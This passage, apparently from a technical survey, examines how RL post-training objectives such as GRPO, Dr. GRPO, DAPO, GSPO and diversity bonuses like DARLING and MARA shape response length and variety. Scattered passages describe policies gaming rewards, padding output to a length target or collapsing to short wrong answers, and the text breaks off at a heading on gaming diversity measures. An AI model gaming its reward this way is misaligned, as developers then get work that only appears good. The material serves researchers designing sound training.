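| GRPO | 2.00 | 0.67 | −2.00 | −0.67 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| DAPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GSPO | 2.00 | 0.67 | −2.00 | −0.67 |

In this group, GRPO makes correct answers shorter and wrong ones longer, and the two effects on average length cancel. Real groups are rarely so balanced, because wrong answers tend to be longer. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's wrong answers on the 2024 AIME competition averaged 736 reasoning steps and its correct answers 245, with about 34 tokens per step in both. When most long responses are wrong, a loss that isn't divided by response length discourages length, and GRPO's division removes much of that pressure.

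*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar pattern with a simpler training method. Training on both correct and wrong responses led to longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, and wrong answers accounted for a disproportionate share of the extra length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, even though PPO's formula sums over tokens. Some of the growth in length that researchers took as a sign of better reasoning may therefore have come from the code.

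### Giving every token equal weight

Dr. GRPO, the correction from Liu, Chen and colleagues, divides by a constant $L$, such as the generation limit, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} w_{i,t}\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

The table above uses $L$ = 2,000. Within a group, every token in a correct answer has the same positive weight and every token in a wrong answer has the same negative weight, regardless of the response's length.

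In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, responses grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO largely stopped this later growth and gave much shorter wrong answers on the benchmarks, with about the same accuracy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a noisier gradient as one drawback of Dr. GRPO.

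*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* notes that Dr. GRPO as published also omits the KL penalty. The length correction does not require this, so a developer who wants to preserve diversity can keep the penalty. GRPO's usual formula averages the KL term over each response's tokens, so each token in a long response is pulled less strongly towards the reference model than each token in a short one. Dividing by a constant instead of the response length removes that difference too.

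DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} w_{i,t}\,A_i$$

Within a group, this has the same effect on correct and wrong answers as Dr. GRPO. But each token in a group of 16,000 tokens still has a quarter of the weight of a token in another prompt's group of 4,000. Averaging over the whole batch instead removes this difference between prompts.

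The token-level average contributed little to DAPO's gain in accuracy. *DAPO* (2025) reports a series of runs on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each adding one change to the last. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 30% with plain GRPO. Ignoring responses that hit the generation limit raised it to 36%, and a wider clipping limit raised it to 38%. A penalty near the length limit brought it to 41%, the token-level average to 42%, and skipping prompts with all-correct or all-wrong groups to 50%. The order of the additions affects how much each appears to contribute, but handling cut-off responses well evidently mattered more here than reweighting tokens. The developers kept the token-level average mainly because it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

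The choice of divisor matters most when responses to the same prompt vary widely in length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that GRPO's division by response length made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but not on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Among responses to the same prompt, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean for the base model and 0.45 times the mean for the distilled one.

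### Length-normalised ratios in GSPO

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) divides by length for a different reason. Large training runs often make several updates on one batch, so the policy changes between writing a response and learning from it. The probability ratios in the loss are meant to correct for this. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaced GRPO's ratio for each token with a single ratio for the whole response:

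$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

If every token has become 0.1% more likely, the ratio without the exponent would be 1.11 for a 100-token response and 2.72 for a 1,000-token one. With the exponent, both ratios are 1.001, so the same clipping range suits short and long responses. However, $s_i$ no longer corrects exactly for the change in the policy, as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. *ReSPO* (2026) adds that a short and a long response can get the same weight even when their total probabilities have changed by very different factors.

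GSPO's objective averages $s_i A_i$ over the group. It does not explicitly divide the loss by length, but differentiating $s_i$ brings back the factor $1/|y_i|$. Each token therefore still gets more reinforcement in a short correct answer and less discouragement in a long wrong one.

Clipping can then favour short answers. GSPO clips whole responses, which excludes about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO's clipping. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the usual wider upper limit excludes more wrong responses than correct ones. The remaining updates come mostly from correct responses, where dividing by length favours brevity. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with each loss, keeping other settings the same, responses grew under GRPO and shrank sharply under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to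 the training data prevented the collapse, so the loss alone does not determine whether responses grow or shrink.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the unwanted factor. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching from GSPO to LUSPO raised average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks from 37.3% to 41.3% and average response length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 59.2% to 76.3% and made responses 63% longer. Removing a length bias can therefore make responses longer.

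### Deducting length from the reward

A neutral loss still lets answers grow if longer ones earn more reward. A developer who wants shorter answers has to change the reward itself. Let $R$ be the original reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ the length of the response. Common versions are:

- a linear penalty, $R - \lambda\ell$
- a penalty near the limit, which is zero up to $L_{\max} - L_{\text{buffer}}$ tokens and rises in a straight line to 1 at $L_{\max}$
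- a penalty relative to other correct answers, $R\left[1 - \alpha\,\sigma\left((\ell - m)/s\right)\right]$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function
- a target length, $R - \lambda\,|\ell - L_T|$
- a multiplier, $R / (1 + \alpha\ell/\bar{\ell})$, where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group

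The next table shows their effect on the same four responses. Each cell gives the new reward, with the GRPO advantage in brackets. The linear and target-length versions use $\lambda$ = 0.0002, and the target is 1,500 tokens. The limit is 1,600 tokens with a buffer of 400. The relative penalty uses $\alpha$ = 0.4, and the multiplier uses $\alpha$ = 0.5.

| Penalty | Correct, 500 tokens | Correct, 1,500 tokens | Wrong, 500 tokens | Wrong, 1,500 tokens |
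|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.00 (−1.00) | 0.00 (−1.00) |
| Linear | 0.90 (1.18) | 0.70 (0.78) | −0.10 (−0.78) | −0.30 (−1.18) |
| Near the limit | 1.00 (1.40) | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.00 (−0.20) | −0.75 (−1.40) |
| Relative to correct answers | 0.89 (1.21) | 0.71 (0.76) | 0.00 (−0.99) | 0.00 (−0.99) |
| Target length | 0.80 (0.78) | 1.00 (1.18) | −0.20 (−1.18) | 0.00 (−0.78) |
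| Multiplier | 0.80 (1.30) | 0.57 (0.65) | 0.00 (−0.97) | 0.00 (−0.97) |

The linear penalty is the same deduction per token as in length-regularised DPO. At $\lambda$ = 0.0002, an extra 100 tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 2 percentage points to avoid lowering the expected reward. However, the penalty also gives short wrong answers a higher reward than long ones. If all four responses were wrong, the short ones would have an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1, however small $\lambda$ was, because GRPO rescales the differences in reward. Training would then reward stopping early on problems the model cannot yet solve.

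Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of failure in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. When they added a length term to the reward, responses quickly became shorter and the task reward fell at every strength they tried. Their method, GR3, uses the multiplier instead, so a wrong answer scores zero whatever its length. It also works with graded scores from a reward model, provided they are never negative. A score of −1 would become −0.8 for the short response and −0.57 for the long one, so the penalty would favour the long one.

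A length penalty that applies only near the token limit doesn't affect most responses. DAPO's penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480. It mainly discourages responses that would otherwise reach the limit, and has no effect on padding in a 5,000-token answer.

An exact target length can cause padding. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests shopping queries, warns that a policy can fill its token budget with repetition. In the table, the long correct answer gets a higher reward under the target than the short one, even if the short one is just as good. A ceiling avoids this because it does not penalise short answers.

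Length penalties that compare correct answers with each other do not reward short wrong answers. But when every response to an easy prompt is correct, length alone determines the advantage. Adaptive length penalty (ALP), one of the methods Nohara and colleagues tested, deliberately puts more pressure on easy prompts. It multiplies a linear penalty by the policy's accuracy on the prompt, with a minimum of $1/K$, so that hard problems keep more room for reasoning.

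### What shorter answers cost in accuracy

Li, Lou and colleagues compared several penalties after 800 training steps on the hard AIME 2024 and the easier MATH-500. In the cut-off runs, responses over a fixed length received no credit.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a penalty | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
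| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Relative to correct answers, α = 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Relative to correct answers, α = 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

Fixed cut-offs lowered accuracy on AIME but hardly affected it on the easier MATH-500, whereas the relative penalty lowered accuracy on MATH-500 and preserved it on AIME. Making the relative penalty's coefficient 20 times as large shortened MATH-500 answers by only another 6%. This could be because rescaling gives length the same influence at either coefficient when every answer in a group is correct. GR3 avoided both accuracy losses in these runs, partly because its developers calibrated the penalty so that it would not outweigh the advantage of typical good answers.

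Liu, Dong and colleagues blame the optimisation rather than the cut-off. At the start of their training, with a limit of 4,000 tokens, all 16 responses earned zero for nearly half the prompts, so those prompts contributed nothing. The cut-off also made rewards noisier. Their recipe, DLER, skips prompts whose responses all earn the same reward, normalises advantages over the whole batch and raises the upper clipping limit.

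With these changes, responses from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model shrank from 13,241 to 3,230 tokens on AIME 2024, while accuracy stayed at about 55%. On the easier MATH benchmark, they shrank from 3,999 to 1,634 tokens and accuracy rose slightly. These figures compare the model before and after this training, so they show that its responses can be much shorter without reducing its original accuracy. Finding out how much more accurate the model might have become without the length limit would require a comparison with the same training without that limit.

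A stronger starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron, lost accuracy after similar training with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, while its token use fell from 9,899 to 3,867. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to public training data that was too easy for the model. They recovered the accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down by 30%, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% with 5,013 tokens.

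Shortening responses can also remove the points where a model tries another approach. In DLER, the tokens that clipping most often excluded included "Wait" and "Alternatively", so the recipe widens the clipping limit. The number of such words per response still fell from 207 to 51 on AIME. Token entropy rose slightly, but DLER did not count how many solution methods the model still used.

To find the best length, Nohara and colleagues trained three models with length penalties of different strengths, keeping other settings matched and using no KL penalty. Accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a length penalty. But on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the models. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.4% in its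 shortest configuration to 35.6% in its longest.

The best response length also depends on whether people use a single sample or take a majority vote over many. As responses grew, the most common answer was correct more often, even where the accuracy of single samples had stopped improving, so majority voting may call for longer responses.

In other ablations from 2026, longer outputs seemed to improve accuracy for one model but not for another. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO averaged 42.3% accuracy with 4,461 tokens on four mathematics benchmarks. Penalising redundant tokens cut length to between 1,806 and 2,291 tokens, but accuracy fell to about 36%. A larger reward for informative tokens raised accuracy to 39.9% with 2,179 tokens. In *ATLAS* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, removing the length penalty made outputs 43.8%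 longer with no gain in accuracy.

The size of the deduction also matters. *ExpThink* (2026) varied the reward for correct but overlong answers. When the reward was 0, these answers earned no more than wrong ones, and the model learned to give very short, mostly wrong answers. Raising the reward from the default of 0.5 to 0.7 improved accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most benchmarks but made responses over 50% longer.

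Changing the length incentive or limit during training can also reduce the loss of accuracy. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that a constant penalty stops reasoning from growing before accuracy has levelled off, and proposes rewarding length early in training and penalising it later. ThinkPrune, as *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes it, lowers a length cut-off in three stages, from 4,096 to 3,072 and then 2,048 tokens. A developer who tries either approach should check accuracy separately on easy and hard problems at each stage, since average accuracy can hold steady while accuracy on one group falls.

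Nohara and colleagues also tried to limit length without a penalty by training on only the 8 shortest of 16 responses, but responses grew longer than in the unpenalised baseline. They suspect this happened because discarding long responses removed long wrong answers that training could otherwise have discouraged.

### Correcting the reward model

When the reward comes from a learned model, the developer can try to remove that model's bias toward longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that longer responses accounted for most of the increase in reward during RLHF in three settings. Training on a reward that measured only length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. These results concern the models and evaluations of that time, and do not establish how much of the gain in current models comes from length.

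ODIN, a 2024 method, separates length from quality when training the reward model. It gives the model two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Reinforcement learning uses only the second.

A developer can also correct a finished reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a standard version, which fits a linear regression of the score on length and other measurable features, then subtracts the part due to length:

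$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - g\,\ell(y)$$

Here $g$ is the regression coefficient for length with the other features held constant. If the score rises by 0.3 for every 100 extra tokens, the correction subtracts 0.6 more from a response that is 200 tokens longer than another. If the other features don't capture the difference between padding and useful detail, the correction may penalise both.

The length coefficient also describes only the data used to estimate it. If the score rises by 0.5 per 100 tokens on the policy's later responses, subtracting 0.3 per 100 tokens still leaves a reward for length. The developer needs to re-estimate the coefficient on fresh samples as training proceeds. The subtraction can also change how widely the scores vary, which changes how strongly a given KL coefficient keeps the policy close to its reference.

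*Reward Bias Substitution* also tested a direct length penalty on top of a reward model, using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.02 to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The penalty deducted 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, but the model grew overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change even with the penalty, so multiple-choice tests can miss the damage from a length penalty.

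## Adding diversity penalties and bonuses

A diversity term gives more weight to a new correct solution than to another copy of a familiar one. A KL penalty can at best preserve the reference model's mix of correct answers, but a diversity term can make that mix more even than it was at the start. Developers have added such terms to the reward, the target distribution, the training data and the search for new answers.

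### Changing the reward

The simplest design deducts points from a response for its average similarity to the others in its group. Giving a bonus for its average difference from them instead has the same effect. If similarity runs from 0 to 1 and the weights are equal, the two rewards differ only by a constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average.

DARLING, the method from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplies instead of adding. A trained classifier decides whether two responses have the same meaning, and the reward is the quality score times the share of the other responses that differ:

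$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses in the group, and $d$ is 1 if the classifier judges a pair different and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four responses have quality scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the first three are alike. Each of those three differs from only one of the other three responses, so its reward falls to 0.3. The fourth differs from all the others, so its reward stays at 0.8. Training with the diversity term makes only the fourth response more likely, whereas training on the quality scores alone would make it less likely.

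The table shows what happens in the same group if the fourth response is worse.

| Reward | Each similar response, quality 0.9 | Different response, quality 0.8 | Different response, quality 0.25 | Different response, quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Quality times difference | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Bonus with weight 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
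| Bonus with weight 1 | 1.23 | 1.80 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Bonus with weight 2 | 1.57 | 2.80 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

An additive bonus can reward bad but unusual answers. With a weight of 1, an answer of quality 0.25 that differs from the three good ones outranks them, and with a weight of 2, even a worthless one does. A weight of 0.3 changes the ranking only among answers of similar quality.

With multiplication, a worthless answer earns no reward however unusual it is, but a poor answer can still outrank better ones. In this group, a different response needs a quality of just over 0.3 to outrank the others. In a group of eight with seven similar responses, it needs only 0.13. Quality scores also have to be non-negative, because multiplying −0.9 by a third gives −0.3, which raises the score of a repeated response.

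Multiplying quality by diversity also weakens the learning signal as a policy collapses. If seven of eight responses are the same correct answer and the eighth is wrong, a correct response earns only 0.14 more than the wrong one, compared with 1 without the multiplication. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore the gap, but DARLING omits it. If all eight responses are alike, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

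An additive bonus is safer when an automatic check scores each answer 1 or 0, because a bonus with a weight below 1 can't make up for a wrong answer. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for an idealised objective that adds $\lambda$ times the average difference between pairs of responses. If differences are at most 1 and $\lambda$ is below 0.5, every optimal policy gives only correct answers and keeps some probability on every correct mode.

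The main DARLING experiments trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt and a separate reward model for quality. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Win rates come from AlpacaEval, and the last column is the average number of different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Different answers |
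|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO, no division by standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Additive bonus | 53.2% | 5.23 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| DARLING, with division by standard deviation | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING, n-grams instead of the classifier | 53.8% | 3.59 |

GRPO lost more than half of the starting model's variety, while DARLING kept all of it. The additive bonus did nearly as well as DARLING, probably because the developers first put quality and difference on the same scale. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small, noisy differences between reward-model scores. Dropping that division produced more than half of DARLING's gain in win rate over GRPO, but by itself hardly affected diversity.

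The diversity counts may overstate DARLING's diversity, because its classifier was trained on the same human annotations as the one in NoveltyBench. The mathematics results don't have this weakness. On four competition benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 26.9% on a single attempt with DARLING and 23.4% with GRPO. Its pass@128 was 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO.

The extra computation comes from running the classifier. Comparing every pair of responses takes 28 comparisons for eight responses and 120 for sixteen. For mathematics, the classifier was a 4-billion-parameter model, about the size of the smaller of the policies being trained.

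Similarity penalties have a weaker record. A 2024 method for generating varied test cases adds rewards for low n-gram overlap, low embedding similarity and high entropy. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied it to summarisation with four small models. Compared with ordinary RLHF, n-gram diversity rose slightly in all four, but in three of them the embeddings of ten summaries of the same post became more similar, even though the reward penalised such similarity. One possible reason is that the test compared only answers to the same prompt, while training compared a different set of samples.

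### Changing the target

MARA, the reward correction from GX-Chen and colleagues, aims for a policy in which all good answers are equally likely. The developer sets a quality threshold $\tau$. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, $z$. The new reward is

$$\bar{R}(y) = \begin{cases} R(y) & \text{if } R(y) < \tau \\ R(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right] & \text{if } R(y) \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

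A good answer thus gets a higher reward the rarer it is under the reference model. In the earlier pair, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had 1.0 and −5.95. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a threshold of 0.7, the common answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.75. The rare answer's reward becomes 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.90 = 0.94. The two answers are then equally likely at the optimum, whereas with the original rewards the rare one would be 1.8 times as likely as the common one.

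Subtracting the KL cost from the new reward shows what MARA does above the threshold:

$$\bar{R}(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = R(z) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \beta \log \pi(y)$$

The reference probability of $y$ cancels, so the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus that applies only to good answers. This has two drawbacks. Differences in quality above the threshold $\tau$ no longer affect the target, so $\tau$ has to be high enough that any answer above it is acceptable. The target also spreads probability evenly over individual responses rather than solution modes, so a mode with 35 acceptable wordings would get 83% of the probability and a mode with seven would get 17%. Since there are far more possible long responses than short ones, the same effect could make answers longer.

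In the 1-or-2 task, where ordinary KL-penalised training usually collapsed, many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, setting the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards. They built this version of MARA on RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, and the table compares MARA with both.

| Training | Training reward | Reward from another model | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Different answers |
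|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Embedding diversity fell in every trained model and was lowest for MARA with reverse KL. MARA's lead in the number of different answers is clear only with forward KL, since the standard errors are about 0.25. Both versions of MARA scored highest on a reward model not used in training, which is a stronger result.

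The method suits drug discovery because chemists want many different candidate molecules. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a standard reinforcement-learning method for generating molecules, and ran each version five times on two tasks. At the lower of two quality thresholds, the average number of unique good molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on the other. At the higher threshold, it rose from 1,614 to 1,796 and from 1,098 to 1,235. MARA also needed fewer reward evaluations, which matters when each one is a simulation that takes a lot of computation. But it did not consistently broaden the range of molecular structures. In one comparison, the number of clearly different structures fell from 67 to 59.

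MARA adds almost no computation, because a KL-penalised run already calculates the reference probabilities it uses.

### Changing the training data

In preference training, a developer can change which responses form the pairs without changing the loss. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DivPO. It samples a pool of responses, scores them with a reward model and groups those near the top and those near the bottom of the score range. The rarest response in the top group becomes the preferred example, and the most common one in the bottom group becomes the rejected example. If scores run from 3 to 5 and the cut-off $\rho$ is 30%, the top group contains responses scoring at least 4.4 and the bottom group contains those scoring at most 3.6. Meta-rewarding uses nearly the same rule to control length, but prefers the shortest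 good response instead of the rarest.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The starting model used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Each trained model then produced 10,000 descriptions. The diversity score is the number of unique values divided by the number of validly formatted descriptions, averaged over the three attributes.

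| Training | Diversity | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO on stored samples | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO on stored samples | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DPO on fresh samples | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO on fresh samples | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Training on fresh samples made DPO's collapse worse, because each update narrowed the data for the next, but it improved DivPO. DivPO's gain over the starting model is larger than the scores suggest, because the unique share naturally falls as the number of valid descriptions grows. The starting model produced about 1,400 different first names, while DivPO produced about 5,200.

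The advantage was much smaller for full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models to suggest five keywords for a story title, then had the original Llama model write a paragraph from each set. With $\rho$ at 20%, the stories contained 784 unique words per title, compared with 766 for the original model and 708 for DPO. But their quality score was 0.1603, slightly below the original model's 0.1609 and DPO's 0.1638, so varied keywords did not clearly improve both quality and variety over the original model.

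Using the model's own probabilities to identify rare responses worked best and took the least compute. In the keyword task, this method raised the number of unique words by 35% over the starting model, while asking a 405-billion-parameter model to pick the most and least diverse responses raised it by only 2%. The probability of a whole response falls with every token, so the method would favour long answers when response lengths vary. For the invented people, Lanchantin and colleagues divided the log-probability by length. Sampling is DivPO's main computational demand, and the keyword task required 100 responses to each of 5,000 training prompts.

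Online training for tasks with an automatic check allows a different approach. Re:Max, the October 2026 method from d'Aliberti and colleagues, is a form of replay. Alongside ordinary reward training, the policy keeps practising the first correct answer it found for each solution mode. For a prompt $x$ with $k$ stored modes, the replay loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(-\frac{1}{T_j}\log \pi(y_j \mid x)\right)$$

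where $y_j$ is the stored answer for mode $j$ and $T_j$ is its length in tokens. Training stores at most 16 modes per prompt.

In an idealised model that treats each mode as a single option, replay pushes a mode's logit upward by $1/k - p$ times the replay weight, where $k$ is the number of stored modes and $p$ is the mode's probability, so the rarest modes get the strongest push. If one of two stored modes has fallen to a probability of 0.001, the replay weight of 0.1 used in the experiments gives a push of about 0.05. The expected push from ordinary reward training is at most 0.002 if advantages are no larger than 1.

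Re:Max gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a 90% higher pass@8 than Dr. GRPO did and 1.9 times as many effective modes, averaged over the five ModeBench domains. It also beat eight other training methods on average, though some of them excelled in one domain. In meal planning, for example, GAPO produced 2.9 times as many effective modes as its baseline. Replay worked partly because it weighted modes equally. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead replayed modes in proportion to how often the policy found them, results on graph colouring fell by about 0.6 modes per prompt and 6.6 points of pass@8.

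The extra modes also helped when an option was ruled out. In another test, d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers to a problem from each model, then ruled out one option, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models trained with replay were more likely to have given at least one answer that still worked.

Replay needs no extra sampling, but it adds a training update on the stored examples. That update took little compute here because answers were at most a few hundred tokens long. Replaying reasoning of 10,000 tokens would take far more. The method also requires a checker that can identify modes, and it cannot preserve a mode that the policy has never produced.

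### Rewarding exploration

Other methods encourage the policy to try answers it has rarely given. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* counts final answers, which is feasible because even a large number of samples from the starting models contained fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. One version adds a bonus to the advantage of each response:

$$b(x, a) = \min\left\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

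where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times training has sampled answer $a$ to question $x$. This bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results, perhaps because it kept drawing the policy back to wrong answers. Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus worked better. An answer then gets a positive signal while its count is below four and a negative one when its count is above four.

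A policy could maximise this historical bonus by filling a whole group with one answer that it has rarely given before. The batch version instead deducts points for repetition within the group:

$$b_{\text{batch}}(y_i) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a_j]$$

If six of eight responses give the same correct answer, each loses reward equal to 5/8 of the bonus weight, while a wrong answer that appears once loses nothing. As with any additive term, the weight has to be small enough that being correct still matters more than being different.

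The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on mathematics with three random seeds. Both versions generally improved pass@k over GRPO. The historical version was slightly better at finding new answers during training, while the batch version had better pass@k at large $k$ by the end of training.

Most of the added variety was among wrong answers. On questions the Qwen model had already solved, eight samples contained 2.28 different final answers on average with either GRPO or the batch penalty. On unsolved questions, the average rose from 4.81 with GRPO to 5.39 with the batch penalty. A competition problem usually has only one correct final answer, so more variety in final answers means more distinct wrong ones. This variety can lead the model to its first correct solution, but it does not give users several correct methods to choose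 from. The batch penalty adds negligible computation because comparing final answers needs no additional model.

For tasks with no final answers to count, CD-RLHF (Sun and colleagues) rewards unfamiliar text. A network predicts the reference model's internal representation of the text once the next token is added. The prediction error becomes a bonus for that token, unless the token was the policy's most likely choice. The network learns as training proceeds, so text that appears often becomes predictable and gets a smaller bonus. The method adds little computation because the prediction network is small and the KL penalty already requires running the reference model.

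The bonus prevented only part of the diversity loss caused by RLHF. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average embedding similarity between summaries of the same post rose from 0.538 to 0.702 with ordinary RLHF and to 0.672 with CD-RLHF. The bonus thus prevented about a fifth of the loss by this measure and about 37% of the loss in n-gram diversity. The reward-model score did not fall, but Sun and colleagues computed it with the same reward model they used in training, so it is weak evidence about quality.

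EVOL-RL (Zhou et al.) uses novelty in a training loop that has no ground-truth labels. The policy answers each question several times, and the most common final answer serves as the label. The baseline, TTRL, rewards only agreement with that majority. This can raise accuracy, but it also makes other answers rarer, including correct ones that could have overturned a wrong majority.

EVOL-RL adds a novelty score for each response's reasoning:

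$$u_i = 1 - \frac{\bar{s}_i + m_i}{2}$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the average embedding similarity to the other responses on the same side of the vote, and $m_i$ is the similarity to the closest response on either side. The method rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 on each side. A majority response then earns between 0.5 and 1 and a minority response between −1 and −0.5, so no amount of novelty can lift a minority response above a majority one.

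The rescaling can magnify trivial differences in novelty. If three responses have novelty scores of 0.050, 0.051 and 0.052, the rescaled values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so a difference of 0.001 changes the reward by half a point. However, novelty still provides a training signal when all responses agree, whereas TTRL provides none in that case.

The results over TTRL were large. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the questions from AIME 2024 and tested it on AIME 2025.

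| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| EVOL-RL without the entropy bonus | 6.6% | 27.8% |
| EVOL-RL without wider clipping | 8.1% | 31.1% |

On this training set, the entropy bonus and the wider clipping limit mattered more than novelty. With a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, novelty mattered most, and removing it lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%.

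Zhou and colleagues also found that, among questions on which the majority was wrong, the share with at least one correct minority answer fell from 45.1% to 38.3% between steps 40 and 105 under TTRL but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The combination also helped when an automatic check supplied the correct labels, raising pass@16 on AIME 2025 by 9 points over ordinary GRPO. Most of the added computation comes from embedding every response, since comparing the embeddings takes little.

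### How policies game diversity measures

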